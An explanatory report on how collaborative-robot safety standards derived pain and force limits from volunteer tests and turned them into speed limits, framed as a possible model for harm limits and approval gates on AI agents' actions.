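# Setting numerical harm limits for AI agents, and the example of pain limits for collaborative robots

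## What a harm limit is and why AI agents might need one

A harm limit is a number that sets the most harm one action, contact or task may cause. Factories already use such limits for robots that work beside people without a fence. Safety standards cap how hard these robots may press or strike each part of a worker's body. Similar limits might work for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions themselves, such as sending messages, buying things or changing files.

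*Safe co-operation between human beings and robots*, a page from PEROSH, a network of European workplace-safety institutes, gives the example of a robot that lifts and positions a heavy workpiece while a worker welds light iron hooks to it. The worker is close to the arm and the tool, so the arm may bump the worker. A fence would prevent this, but it would also keep the worker from reaching the workpiece to weld it.

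Someone might give an AI agent a payment card, an email account and access to a disk, and ask it to handle routine chores. The agent renews a software subscription, writes to a landlord about a broken boiler and deletes old files to free up space. Most of these actions do no damage, but occasionally one will. The user may have meant to drop the subscription, the email may mention something the landlord should not know, or the deleted folder may have held the only copy of a tax record. The user could insist on approving every step, but then the agent would save very little work.

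### What a gate can consult

A gate is a check that comes before an action and lets it run, blocks it or sends it to a person. The credit limit on a bank card is one example. A gate can base its decision on a harm limit, an estimate of expected harm, or a rule about kinds of action.

Expected harm is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its size, added up over all such outcomes. Suppose the agent is about to delete a folder of old photographs, with a 1% chance that the user still wants them (a $500 loss) and a 5% chance that the deletion breaks a shared album ($20 worth of time to repair). The expected harm is 0.01 × $500 + 0.05 × $20, or $6.

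A gate that allows any action with an expected harm below $10 would allow the deletion. A gate with a harm limit of $100 per action would block it, because the loss could reach $500, even though the chance of that is only 1%. A gate that requires a person's agreement before an agent deletes files that have no backup would send the question to the user, whatever the chance or size of the loss.

The example oversimplifies in one respect, because a gate that works from expected harm also needs a ceiling ($10 here), which somebody has to choose. The robot limits differ in the source of their numbers, which are based largely on tests in which volunteers said when pressure began to hurt. A ceiling on expected harm would instead be calculated from how much it is worth to avoid the possible losses.

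### Why robots without fences forced the question

For a long time, robots did not need a numerical harm limit. Applications traditionally kept operators out of the area while the robot was active, according to *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), so nobody had to decide how hard a moving robot may touch a person. This separation also meant that many jobs that require a person's involvement could not be automated.

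Without a fence around it, a robot can collide with people. The research institute of Germany's statutory workplace accident insurers, BGIA (2009), addressed this problem early. It accepted that good controls could make collisions rare but would still leave some risk, and concluded that the injury from any collision had to stay within low, tolerable levels. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, make much the same point about current machines: even when the robot's path is carefully planned, people move in ways that nobody foresaw. A limit is useful only if the robot can still do its job within it, since, as they also remark, leaving the robot switched off would trivially satisfy the safety standards.

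Roberta Nelson Shea, who later led the ISO working group on industrial robot safety, asked in a 2016 set of slides, *Collaborative Robot Technical Specification ISO/TS 15066 Update*, why a robot should not touch a person if the person comes to no harm. On the same slide, she asked the harder question of when repeated contact that starts out painless becomes painful and unacceptable. Another slide ranks the effects of contact by increasing force or energy, from the sensation of touch through pain and minor injury to reversible and finally irreversible injury. Collaborative work is permitted only towards the lower end of this scale.

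Two of those levels matter most for the standards. Pain onset is the load at which a person first feels pressure turn into slight pain, and injury onset is the load at which the first bruise or swelling appears. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, allows a limit to be based on either one, depending on the collision risk in the application.

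Choosing between a pain limit and an injury limit is partly a decision about what workers should have to put up with. BGIA's 2009 limits allowed collisions that hurt, but not ones that caused bleeding wounds, fractures, or anything above category 1 (minor) on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade severity. In the insurers' later guidance, DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), the pressure limits come from pain tests and the force limits from published research on injuries, so one row of the table can contain both a pain limit and an injury limit.

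### Power and force limiting

People ordinarily use the term "collaborative robot" for a robot in an application where people may share its space and touch it. There are four established ways to run one. The robot can stop when a person enters its space, move only when the person guides it by hand, or slow down and keep its distance as the person approaches. The fourth way, power and force limiting, allows contact but caps its force and pressure. Zanella and colleagues note that it is the only one of the four that takes physical contact between robot and person into account.

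To keep a robot under the caps, designers put sensors in the arm that monitor torque, force and speed, and stop the motion when a reading goes too high. They also use rounded edges, padding and elastic grippers. An engineer then tests the robot by letting it strike or squeeze a measuring device about as stiff as the relevant body part. If either the force or the pressure exceeds its limit, the application fails. According to DGUV, the usual remedy is to lower the robot's force and speed settings and, if the pressure is still too high, to redesign the surfaces.

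Force and pressure need separate limits because they do different damage. BGIA gives the example of a hand caught against a surface, with assumed limits of 135 newtons of force and 50 newtons per square centimetre of pressure. Both limits are reached at the same force when the contact area is 2.7 square centimetres (135 divided by 50). For a smaller area, the pressure limit is stricter, so a bolt head of one square centimetre may push with only 50 newtons. For a larger area, the force limit is stricter. It is needed because a broad, padded surface can load the deeper tissue heavily without producing high pressure at the skin.

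The limits also depend on whether the body part can move away from the robot. Quasi-static contact is slow or lasting, as when the robot clamps a hand against a table. Transient contact is a brief impact after which the body part can move away. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO's 2016 document sets the dividing line at half a second and allows higher loads for transient contact, because tissue withstands a short load better than a sustained one. In the table that DGUV published, the force limit for a clamped hand is 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram load. The limit for a hand that the robot knocks aside is twice that, 280 newtons. No higher limit applies to brief impacts on the skull, forehead or face, and designers must in general lay out the workplace so that the robot does not reach the head at all.

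A single accident can involve both kinds of contact, as when a robot arm strikes a person's wrist and then pins it. The peak of the initial impact has to stay under the transient limit, and the lasting squeeze under the quasi-static limit.

Staying within a force limit does not by itself make a robot safe. Nelson Shea gives the example of a weak robot that juggles knives, which might never exceed the limit but would still be dangerous to stand near. For that reason, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current standard for industrial robot applications, drops the term "collaborative robot" and refers only to collaborative applications, so that engineers assess the robot, tool, workpiece and task together.

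### Who sets the limits, and what weight they carry

The limits have appeared in three successive documents. In October 2009 the German insurers and BGIA published recommendations with limits for fifteen regions of the body. They took the limits from a survey of the injury literature and described them as orientation values that research might change. The institute passed its figures on to the ISO committee, and in February 2016 ISO issued ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, meaning a text that has consensus within a committee but is not quite ready to be a full standard. By then figures from the pain tests had replaced the old pressure limits. For the hand and fingers, the pressure limit rose from 60 newtons per square centimetre to between 190 and 300, depending on the spot, while the clamping force limit rose only from 135 newtons to 140. In a note, ISO told readers to expect further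 changes in later editions. In February 2025 ISO folded most of the specification into a full standard, ISO 10218-2, whose Annex M repeats the contact limits unchanged, as Zanella and colleagues point out. Two of the institute's researchers had predicted in KANBrief's *Safe workplaces involving collaborative robots* (2010) that this last step would take three years, but it took about fifteen.

The people who decide how hard a robot may press on a worker are mostly members of technical committees. ISO's robotics committee wrote the 2025 standard with a European counterpart. ISO states that manufacturers, integrators (the firms that install robots for a particular job), safety bodies, employers and employees' organisations such as trade unions could all take part in the drafting. The accident insurers paid for the pain tests and had an interest in the results.

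In the European Union, following a standard of this sort is one voluntary way to meet the safety requirements of a law, the Machinery Directive. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO 10218-2 gained that status on 7 September 2026 through *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026). The same decision repeals the whole list on 20 January 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive, so this listing lasts less than five months.

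The presumption applies to the standard's normative clauses, which state requirements. The limits are in Annex M, which ISO labels "informative", meaning that its numbers are guidance. A manufacturer may therefore argue for safety on some other basis. But Nelson Shea explains that anyone who chooses to use an informative annex must use all of it as written, so a designer cannot adopt only the generous limits.

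The rules are looser in the United States, where the federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA, has no specific standards for robotics. OSHA's *Robotics* lists industry standards with a warning that they are not OSHA regulations. According to Mehta (2025), in *Updated Standard for Industrial Robots Covers Safety, Offers Clarification*, the American version of ISO 10218 is voluntary but falls under the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. The British edition of ISO's 2016 specification also carries a notice that following it gives no immunity from legal obligations.

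All of these limits apply only in industrial workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. The 2025 ISO standard excludes consumer products, medical uses and service robots that the public can approach.

### Three views on AI agents

An AI agent whose user approves every action is like a robot behind a fence. Removing the approvals means accepting that the agent will sometimes do harm, and whoever removes them has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and what kind. The committees that set pain limits for robots could get a number by pressing an instrument against a volunteer's hand. It is much less clear how to measure a limit for the harm done by a badly judged email.

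There are three main views of what a gate on an agent's actions should be based on. The first is that designers should measure how much of each harm people will tolerate from an agent and cap every action at that level, as the robot standards do for pressure on the skin. The second is that they should estimate the expected harm of each action and base the limit on that estimate, whether or not anyone has measured what people will tolerate. The third is that they should sort actions by kind, above all by how easily, if at all, someone can undo them, and send the dangerous kinds to a person whatever the estimated harm.

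## How pain tests produced limits for each part of the body

The robot limits, the model for the first of these views, draw heavily on tests in a few laboratories, where researchers pressed or struck volunteers until it began to hurt. The tests measured pain thresholds, but researchers and committees had to decide how to turn those thresholds into limits. Teams that later repeated the tests got different numbers.

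### The Mainz tests

The pressure limits that ISO adopted come from the university hospital in Mainz, Germany. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) describes a project that ran there from 2011 to 2014, after a literature search had found no systematic measurements of pain thresholds across the body. The researchers worked with the accident insurers and robot experts from the German standards institute to pick 29 points on the body that matter for safety at work, from the middle of the forehead to the calf.

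The researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, 57 of them men. Forty worked in metalworking firms, and most of the others were students or staff of the university or people they knew. The researchers excluded anyone who was pregnant, took painkillers or blood thinners, or had a heart condition, a clotting disorder or chronic pain. They also excluded people who had any of a wide range of neurological and psychiatric illnesses. The volunteers seem to have been calmer than most people, since 77 of the 100 scored below average for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress.

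The tests used an algometer, a device that presses on the body and records the force. A motor pushed a square plunger with rounded edges, about the size of a thumbnail (1.9 square centimetres), straight into the skin. The force rose by 5 newtons per second at most points, but by only 2 at the temple, the chewing muscle and the neck muscle, because these spots are more sensitive or easier to injure. The subject was told to press a handheld button on first feeling barely noticeable pain, and the plunger then withdrew at once.

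Each subject first did ten practice runs to learn the procedure and lose any fear of it. The researchers then tested the body in three rounds, usually over two days, taking 87 measurements for a man and 84 for a woman (they did not test women's chest muscles). After each measurement, the subject rated the pain on a scale from 0 to 20 and an examiner looked at the skin.

Pain thresholds varied widely. At the chewing muscle, the median threshold was 15 newtons, about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram load, so half of the subjects felt pain at or below that force. A tenth of the measurements were at or below 9 newtons (the 10th percentile), and the 90th percentile was 26 newtons. On the pad of the forefinger, the median was 58 newtons, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 35 and 102. At both points, the 90th percentile was almost three times the 10th. Most of this variation came from differences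 between people. Thresholds were higher in men than in women and higher in metalworkers than in the other subjects, while age made little difference.

The examiners found only 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, or about one in every 750. The bruises, which occurred in ten people, were all on the pelvis, thigh or calf, and none appeared in the first round. DGUV's project summary, *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, concludes that pain thresholds are a safe limit for clamping a healthy person, but warns that the results do not readily apply to people who are ill.

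### From thresholds to a table of limits

Pain thresholds varied among the 100 people tested, but a standard needs one number for each point on the body. According to DGUV, the pressure limits are the 75th percentile of the Mainz results. DGUV's research institute took the force limits from a survey of 180 published sources on injury and aimed for a level just below minor injury. The table shows the limits that ISO adopted for nine of the 29 points.

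| Point on the body | Pressure limit when clamped (N/cm²) | Force limit when clamped (N) | Multiplier for a brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of forehead | 130 | 130 | none |
| Chewing muscle | 110 | 65 | none |
| Shoulder joint | 160 | 210 | 2 |
| Breastbone | 120 | 140 | 2 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 110 | 2 |
| Forefinger pad, non-dominant hand | 270 | 140 | 2 |
| Back of non-dominant hand | 190 | 140 | 2 |
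| Thigh muscle | 250 | 220 | 2 |
| Shin | 220 | 130 | 2 |

The force limit of 65 newtons for the chewing muscle matters mainly for broad or padded robot parts. In the Mainz tests, which used a small, hard plunger, nine out of ten subjects felt pain in that muscle by 26 newtons. A robot part of that shape should reach the pressure limit well before the force reaches 65 newtons.

Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, give a physiological reason why contact with either a sharp edge or a broad pad can hurt. Nerve endings that sense pain send signals to a point in the spinal cord, which passes them on only if their sum exceeds a threshold. The sum can exceed it when a sharp edge sets off a few strong signals or when a broad pad sets off many weak ones.

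The Mainz results also reduced the contact area below which the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit. That area was 2.7 square centimetres in BGIA's example of a trapped hand. On the back of the non-dominant hand, it is now 0.74 square centimetres (140 newtons divided by 190 newtons per square centimetre), about the area of a shirt button. This calculation assumes even pressure across the contact. Real parts press harder at their edges, so they reach the pressure limit at a lower total force.

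### The Fraunhofer tests

The Mainz team tested only clamping. The factor of two for brief impacts comes from older publications. According to DGUV, the multipliers in those publications were at least two and usually higher, so two seemed a cautious choice.

A second team tested this choice at the Fraunhofer institute for factory automation in Magdeburg. Between 2015 and 2019 it ran three studies with 112 volunteers of working age, which produced about 29,000 individual results, according to Behrens and Pliske. For clamping, the researchers used an algometer from the insurers' institute that had built the Mainz algometer, but they drove it with a hand crank. For impacts, they built a pendulum that swung a weight of about 16 kilograms, and in a later session about 6 kilograms, into the subject's body.

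Because subjects could not stop a blow partway, as they could stop a clamp the moment it hurt, the experimenter began with a gentle swing of the pendulum. He or she caught it as it bounced back and released it from a little higher each time until the subject said "stop". The speed rose in steps of 0.05 metres per second, or 0.01 for the head, to a maximum of 1.25 metres per second, roughly walking pace. The researchers estimated the pain threshold as the midpoint between the last painless blow and the first painful one. Subjects wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so that they would not see or hear the blow coming and tense their muscles.

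The team used two contact shapes. One was an aluminium square like the Mainz plunger, which the researchers call semi-sharp. The other was a blunt disc of soft foam, 3 centimetres across. The team's doctors had the tests start with the arms and legs, and allowed tests on the head and most of the trunk only once it was clear that pain came well before injury. They ruled out tests on the neck muscle, because a load on the nerves beside it might make a subject faint and fall. Behrens and Pliske estimated the neck limits by adding a tenth to the figures for the chewing muscle. None of the 112 subjects was injured, even slightly.

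People tolerated more force in a brief blow than in a clamp, but the ratio varied widely across the body. The team calculated that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 for blunt contact and from 1.4 to 5.6 for semi-sharp contact. In the force limits that Behrens and Pliske propose for blunt contact, the ratio is below two at 17 of the 28 points tested. It is 1.3 at the abdomen and 1.4 at the thigh, so a fixed factor of two would allow too much force there. At the pad of the forefinger it is 2.6, so the same factor would be too strict.

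The clamping limits, which ISO doubles to get its limits for blows, are a bigger problem. On the abdomen, ISO allows a clamping force of 110 newtons and a blow of 220. In the Fraunhofer tests, three quarters of the subjects felt pain from a blunt blow to the abdomen at about 80 newtons. At the shoulder, ISO allows a clamping force of 210 newtons, three times the 70 newtons at which three quarters of the subjects felt pain. The gap is smaller on the limbs, and at the shin ISO's 130 newtons is slightly stricter than the Fraunhofer figure of 150. Some gap between injury limits and pain thresholds is to be expected, but this one means a robot can stay within the standard and still hurt nearly everyone it touches on some parts of the body.

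### What the 75th percentile permits

A limit set at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds protects about one quarter of people from pain, because a load at that level exceeds the thresholds of the other three quarters. Readers may mistake the percentile for the share of people protected.

The Fraunhofer team later fitted a curve to its results, which makes it possible to calculate what other choices would have meant:

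y = exp(b₀ + b₁x + a · ln(q / (1 − q)))

Here y is the load at which a share q of people feel pain, and x is the share of men in the group, from 0 to 1. The other three numbers differ for each point on the body and each kind of contact: b₀ is the general level of the thresholds, b₁ is the difference between men and women, and a describes how widely people vary.

For a blunt clamp on the forehead, b₀ is 4.10, b₁ is 0 and a is 0.53. At the 75th percentile, q is 0.75, so q / (1 − q) is 3, and its natural logarithm is about 1.10. The load is then exp(4.10 + 0.53 × 1.10), or about 108 newtons. The team got 107 using unrounded parameters. At the median, the logarithm is zero, so the load is exp(4.10), or 60 newtons. At the 5th percentile, it is about 13 newtons.

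A limit that spared 95% of people from pain on the forehead would be 13 newtons, roughly the weight of a large bottle of water. A limit set at the 75th percentile would expose the most sensitive 5% of people to more than eight times the force at which their pain begins.

The low figure is also the least certain. Only 19 people gave usable results in this test, so the most sensitive 5% is about one person, and the value of 13 newtons depends mostly on the shape of the curve. Even the 75th percentile is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 59 to 211 newtons. A committee would need many more subjects to set a limit that protects sensitive people than to set one at the 75th percentile.

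The sources offer little argument for the 75th percentile in particular. A later Korean paper on impacts, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, defends it by pointing out that very few mild injuries occurred in the tests. But each subject stopped when they felt pain, so the more sensitive ones never experienced a load at the 75th percentile, and the tests cannot show what it would do to them. The low number of bruises in Mainz cannot show this either, for the same reason.

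The choice also affects men and women differently. For a blunt clamp on the breastbone, b₀ is 3.61, b₁ is 0.64 and a is 0.30. The 75th percentile is about 51 newtons for women and 97 for men. The Fraunhofer team assumed a workforce that was 70% male and arrived at a limit of 80 newtons. Under the formula, 80 newtons would cause pain in about 93% of women and 61% of men. To give women the protection that the 75th percentile is meant to provide, a committee would have to use the women's figure for everyone.

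The size of the sex difference is unclear. The Fraunhofer team found it at most points on the trunk, arms and legs, but not on the head or fingers. In *Personal influencing factors for pressure pain threshold in healthy people*, Vervullens, Haenen and colleagues (2022) pooled earlier research and found moderate evidence that sex affects the threshold, but concluded that it may make no difference on the legs. They rated 40 of the 54 studies as having a high risk of bias. The evidence on occupation also conflicts. The metalworkers in Mainz had higher thresholds, but Behrens and Pliske found no significant difference between industrial workers and others.

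### How far repeat studies agree

Researchers later tested three other groups in much the same way as in Mainz. The Fraunhofer team tested a control group of 11 people, using the same shape of plunger. In South Korea, Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 men at 15 points. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact Situations*, tested 40 men in their twenties at all 29 points. The table gives the 75th percentile of the peak pressure at which pain began, in newtons per square centimetre.

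| Point on the body | Muttray and colleagues (ISO's limits) | Park and colleagues | Behrens and Pliske | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of forehead | 130 | 124 | 110 | 61 |
| Back of non-dominant hand | 190 | 234 | 180 | 148 |
| Shin | 220 | 145 | 210 | 87 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 91 | 40 | 39 |
| Palm of non-dominant hand | 260 | 119 | 70 | 88 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 | 94 | 80 | 71 |

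Three of the four groups have roughly similar results for the forehead and the back of the hand, where bone lies close under the skin. On the soft parts of the body, the Mainz figures are between one and a half and nearly four times those of the other groups. If anything, the men in the two Korean groups should have had higher thresholds than the mixed-sex group in Mainz.

Different definitions of pain do not seem to explain the gap. In Mainz, subjects were to stop when the pain was only just noticeable. Park and colleagues used a higher threshold, 4 to 5 on a scale of 10, which they described to subjects as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. Their figures should therefore have been higher than those from Mainz, but they are lower at most points.

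The gap between the Mainz and Magdeburg pressures more likely comes from how the Mainz team worked out peak pressure than from how the two teams tested people. The forces at which pain began were much closer than the pressures. Behrens and Pliske reason that if the teams had tested people in quite different ways, the forces would have differed as much as the pressures did.

To measure pressure, Muttray and colleagues glued a film with 184 tiny sensors to the plunger. The film did not cover the corners, where pressure tends to be highest, so they estimated the pressure there by linear extrapolation from nearby readings. They then scaled all the readings so that the total matched the force on the algometer. If the film had picked up only a small part of the force, this scaling could make the peak many times larger.

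The Mainz results for the abdomen show how large the problem may be. The 90th percentile was 335 newtons per square centimetre for peak pressure but only 36 newtons for force. Spread over the whole plunger, 36 newtons averages about 18 newtons per square centimetre. The peak pressure would have to be about 18 times the average, even though soft tissue ought to spread the load fairly evenly.

The Fraunhofer team also had to estimate the pressure in the corners. It began a computer simulation to check its method but ran out of money to finish it, and its control group was very small. Even so, the Korean results mostly agree with the Fraunhofer results, and ISO's pressure limits for the soft parts of the body are probably too high. According to the Fraunhofer curve, more than 99% of people would feel pain at the abdominal limit of 140 newtons per square centimetre. Behrens and Pliske wrote that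 they did not believe the Mainz limits reflected people's pain thresholds. They strongly recommended their own figures for future standards, but ISO kept the old limits in 2025.

The Fraunhofer team also noticed that a set of 80th percentiles the Mainz researchers published in a 2019 journal article is identical to the 90th percentiles in their 2014 report. For the chewing muscle, for example, both figures are 182 newtons per square centimetre. One of the labels must be wrong, probably through a simple slip, and the Fraunhofer team thinks it is the later one. ISO's limits use the 75th percentile, so the error does not affect them directly, but anyone who took limits from the article would be allowing more pain than they thought.

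Results for impacts also vary. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports tests in which a pendulum of about 13 kilograms struck 37 young men on the upper arm and thigh, at speeds that rose from 0.8 to at most 2 metres per second. The men were free to move with the blow, as a worker usually would be, whereas the Fraunhofer team had strapped the body part in place. Their pain thresholds were higher than the Fraunhofer ones but lower than ISO's limits of 300 newtons for the upper arm and 440 for the thigh.

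The Korean researchers suggest that the straps and Fraunhofer's smaller contact area explain much of the difference between the two sets of tests. In their own tests, a wedge caused pain at a lower force than a rounded cylinder. They doubt that one force limit for each part of the body can cover robots of every shape. They also tried to record pressure, but dropped the data because the film could not reliably measure such short impacts.

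### Why pain and not injury

The limits are meant to prevent injury, but they are based on tests of pain. Park and colleagues give two reasons for this. Accurate data on the onset of mild injury did not exist, and researchers could hardly collect them without injuring volunteers. Pain also begins at a lower load than injury, so a limit that prevents pain should prevent injury too. Experiments on corpses and animals are little help in finding where mild injury begins, because they mostly involve loads heavy enough to kill.

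Researchers know only roughly how far below the threshold for injury pain begins. The Fraunhofer team estimated from a few early studies that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the load at which pain starts. When the team published that estimate in 2022, only one pilot study had looked for the onset of injury in more than one person.

Setting the limit at the 75th percentile uses up part of the threefold margin between pain and injury. Pain comes before injury when the load is compared with each person's own pain threshold, but the limit is above that threshold for three people in four. Suppose that everyone bruised at three times the load at which their own pain began. A blunt clamp of 108 newtons on the forehead would then bruise about 27% of people, according to the Fraunhofer curve. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because sensitivity to pain depends on nerves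 and emotions as well as on how strong the tissue is. Still, the pain tests alone are not enough to show that the limit is safe for the most sensitive people.

The more common complaint is that pain limits are too strict. A robot that isn't allowed to press or strike hard has to move slowly, which may make it not worth buying. The Fraunhofer team expected its own limits to have this effect and called for discussion of whether future standards should allow slight injuries such as bruises.

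Han and colleagues tested a possible middle course by asking their 40 subjects to signal when pain began and then continue until they could bear no more. At the back of the non-dominant hand, the 75th percentile of pressure was 148 newtons per square centimetre at the onset of pain and 668 at the greatest bearable pain. On the abdomen, the figures were 39 and 167. A few subjects had reddened skin or minor bruises afterwards, but none needed treatment. Han and colleagues conclude that limits based on the greatest bearable pain would make robots more productive at little extra risk.

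Their results suggest that healthy young men can take much more than the onset of pain without real damage. But the subjects again chose when to stop, and a standard has to cover women and older workers too. Han and colleagues also define the onset of pain as a level after which a person would go on using the robot, and the greatest bearable pain as a level that makes a person avoid it. A limit set at the greatest bearable pain could therefore allow a faster robot, but a factory would gain little if its workers refused to stand beside it.

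ISO's limits already reach that level in one place, the pelvic bone. The clamping limit there is 180 newtons, and three quarters of these men had reached the most they could bear at 178 newtons from a soft, broad probe. So the complaint that the present limits are too strict does not hold for every part of the body.

KAN (2014), the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, objected to pain as a criterion for other reasons. It had asked the Fraunhofer institute to search for research published since 1945 that could support limits based on injury. The institute assessed 1,036 papers and found only 37 relevant. The study proposed two new categories for standards. Category H, for "harmless", would cover contact below the onset of pain, and category S0 would cover bruises and swelling that heal without treatment and don't break the skin.

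KAN accepted that only research on pain could locate the boundary between the two, but argued that a standard should define its categories by the cause, the physical load on the body, rather than the effect, pain. This makes a standard easier to apply, because an engineer can measure newtons on a test device but cannot measure how much a future worker will be hurt. It helps less with deciding where to set the limit. ISO's table already states its limits in newtons, and under KAN's approach a committee would still have to choose how many of the people tested may feel pain at that load.

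## How a pain limit becomes a limit on a robot's motion

To keep a collision within a force limit, a robot must be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone. Many robots stop when they sense contact, but Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) note in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* that this reaction comes too late to reduce the first spike of force much. It mainly reduces the squeeze that may follow. ISO's documents therefore include a formula that converts a force limit into a speed limit.

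### From force to speed

The formula comes from a simple model in which two masses collide along a straight line with a spring between them. The spring stands for the soft tissue at the point of contact. The masses are effective masses, meaning the share of the robot's mass and of the body's mass that takes part in the collision. The model has five quantities:

- F is the force limit for the body part, in newtons.
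- k is the stiffness of the tissue, in newtons per metre of compression.
- mR is the effective mass of the robot, in kilograms.
- mH is the effective mass of the body part, in kilograms.
- v is the speed of the robot relative to the body part just before contact, in metres per second.

Zanella and colleagues spell out the derivation. If the body part is at rest, all the kinetic energy is in the robot at the start, and it amounts to ½ · mR · v². On contact, the spring slows the robot and pushes the body part away. Compression is greatest when both are moving at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is v · mR / (mR + mH). If a 3-kilogram mass moving at 1 metre per second hits a 1-kilogram mass, for example, both are moving at 0.75 metres per second at that moment. Together they have less kinetic energy than the robot had at the start, and the missing part is in the spring:

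energy in the spring = ½ · v² / (1/mR + 1/mH)

A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

v = F · √((1/mR + 1/mH) / k)

The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so halving the limit halves the speed. A lighter robot may move faster. The permitted speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the tissue's stiffness, so tissue four times as stiff halves it.

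In *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) object that ISO derives this formula by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not bounce apart. They call this assumption highly conservative. Zanella and colleagues reply that the formula does not need it, because the force peaks at the moment of greatest compression, before any bounce. They seem to be right, since the derivation above stops at that moment.

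### A forearm, free and trapped

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce ISO's values for each region of the body. For the forearm, the force limit is 160 newtons, the stiffness is 40 newtons per millimetre and the effective mass is 2 kilograms. The effective mass is higher than the weight of an average man's forearm, about 1.4 kilograms, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. For the thigh, ISO uses the whole body weight of 75 kilograms, because a standing person's leg cannot swing away from a blow.

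The 160 newtons comes from research on injuries, so a speed calculated from it is not strictly a pain limit. To calculate a speed limit based on pain, a designer would multiply the pressure limit by the area of contact and use the result as F.

At 160 newtons, forearm tissue stores 160² / (2 × 40,000), or 0.32 joules, about the energy of a small apple that has fallen 33 centimetres. Suppose the robot's effective mass is 10 kilograms and the forearm is free to move away. The permitted speed is then 160 × √((1/10 + 1/2) / 40,000), or about 0.62 metres per second.

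Now suppose the arm is lying against a table and cannot move away. In the model, the arm then has infinite mass, so 1/mH becomes zero. The permitted speed is 160 × √((1/10) / 40,000), or about 0.25 metres per second, which is 59% lower than for a free arm. The speed must be lower because the tissue of a trapped arm has to absorb all of the robot's kinetic energy, whereas a free arm moves off with the robot and its tissue absorbs only a sixth.

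The difference is larger in practice, because ISO doubles the force limit for a brief blow to a body part that can move away.

| Forearm and a robot of 10 kg effective mass | Force limit (N) | Effective mass of the arm (kg) | Permitted speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief blow, arm free to move | 320 | 2 | 1.24 |
| Clamping limit in ISO's formula | 160 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Clamping limit, arm unable to move | 160 | infinite | 0.25 |

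The middle row could mislead designers. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO lowers the force limit for clamping but does not change the masses in the formula. A designer who followed ISO exactly would let the robot approach a trapped forearm at 0.62 metres per second. The model predicts that the force would then reach about 392 newtons, almost two and a half times the limit. Zanella and colleagues recommend using an infinite mass wherever the robot could trap someone.

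### What else changes the speed

The robot's effective mass is hard to determine. ISO's rule estimates it as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the mass of the tool and anything the robot is carrying. The actual effective mass depends on the robot's posture and the direction of the blow, much as a door is easier to push at the handle than near the hinge. Engineers can calculate it for each posture if they have an accurate model of how the robot's mass is distributed, but manufacturers do not always publish the data.

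Zanella and colleagues compared the two methods for the Franka Emika Panda, a light robot arm, with no tool attached. They used positions on a 5-centimetre grid and 20 directions of contact at each position. For a free forearm, the permitted speed averaged 1.69 metres per second with the posture-dependent mass and 1.32 with ISO's rule for mass. If the robot might trap the forearm, the permitted speed under ISO's rule was only 0.34. If the robot cannot detect which part of the body it might hit, the limit for the face has to apply, which reduces the speed to 0.10 metres per second, or 6% of the first figure.

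ISO's rule is usually conservative, but in some postures the arm's effective mass is higher than the rule gives, so the permitted speed is too high. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose reducing the effective mass by programming the motors so that the arm responds to a push as if it were lighter. In their simulations, this allowed the arm to move faster within the ISO limits.

The permitted speed also depends on the contact area. On the back of the hand, a bolt end of 0.25 square centimetres reaches the pressure limit at about a third of the force limit, so the permitted speed is also about a third. Zanella and colleagues say that increasing the area from 1 to 2 square centimetres would double the speed, which is true only where pressure is the stricter limit. On the back of the hand, force is already the stricter limit at both areas, so the increase would not raise the permitted speed.

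Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, set out to replace ISO's stiffness values, which nobody had tested on people. They used the Fraunhofer pendulum tests to plot how far the tissue at each point on the body compressed as the force rose. The curves typically start flat and then become steep and roughly straight, so a single stiffness value describes only the second part reasonably well. Behrens and Zimmermann argue that a committee cannot adopt new force limits and keep the old stiffness values, because robot tests would then give wrong results.

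### Different readings of one standard

Engineers can also calculate different speed limits because they interpret ISO's 2016 specification differently. It defines quasi-static contact in one place as contact with a body part that cannot move away, and in another it adds that the contact must last for some time. Many collaborative robots pull back as soon as they detect a collision, so a trapped hand may receive only a short blow, which fits the first definition but not the second.

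In *ISO/TS 15066*, a critique named after the specification, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found five ways to assess such a blow. With a force limit of 280 newtons, the UR10e robot's permitted speed towards a hand was 1.25 metres per second if the engineer used ISO's mass for the hand, and 0.28 metres per second if the engineer treated the hand as immovable.

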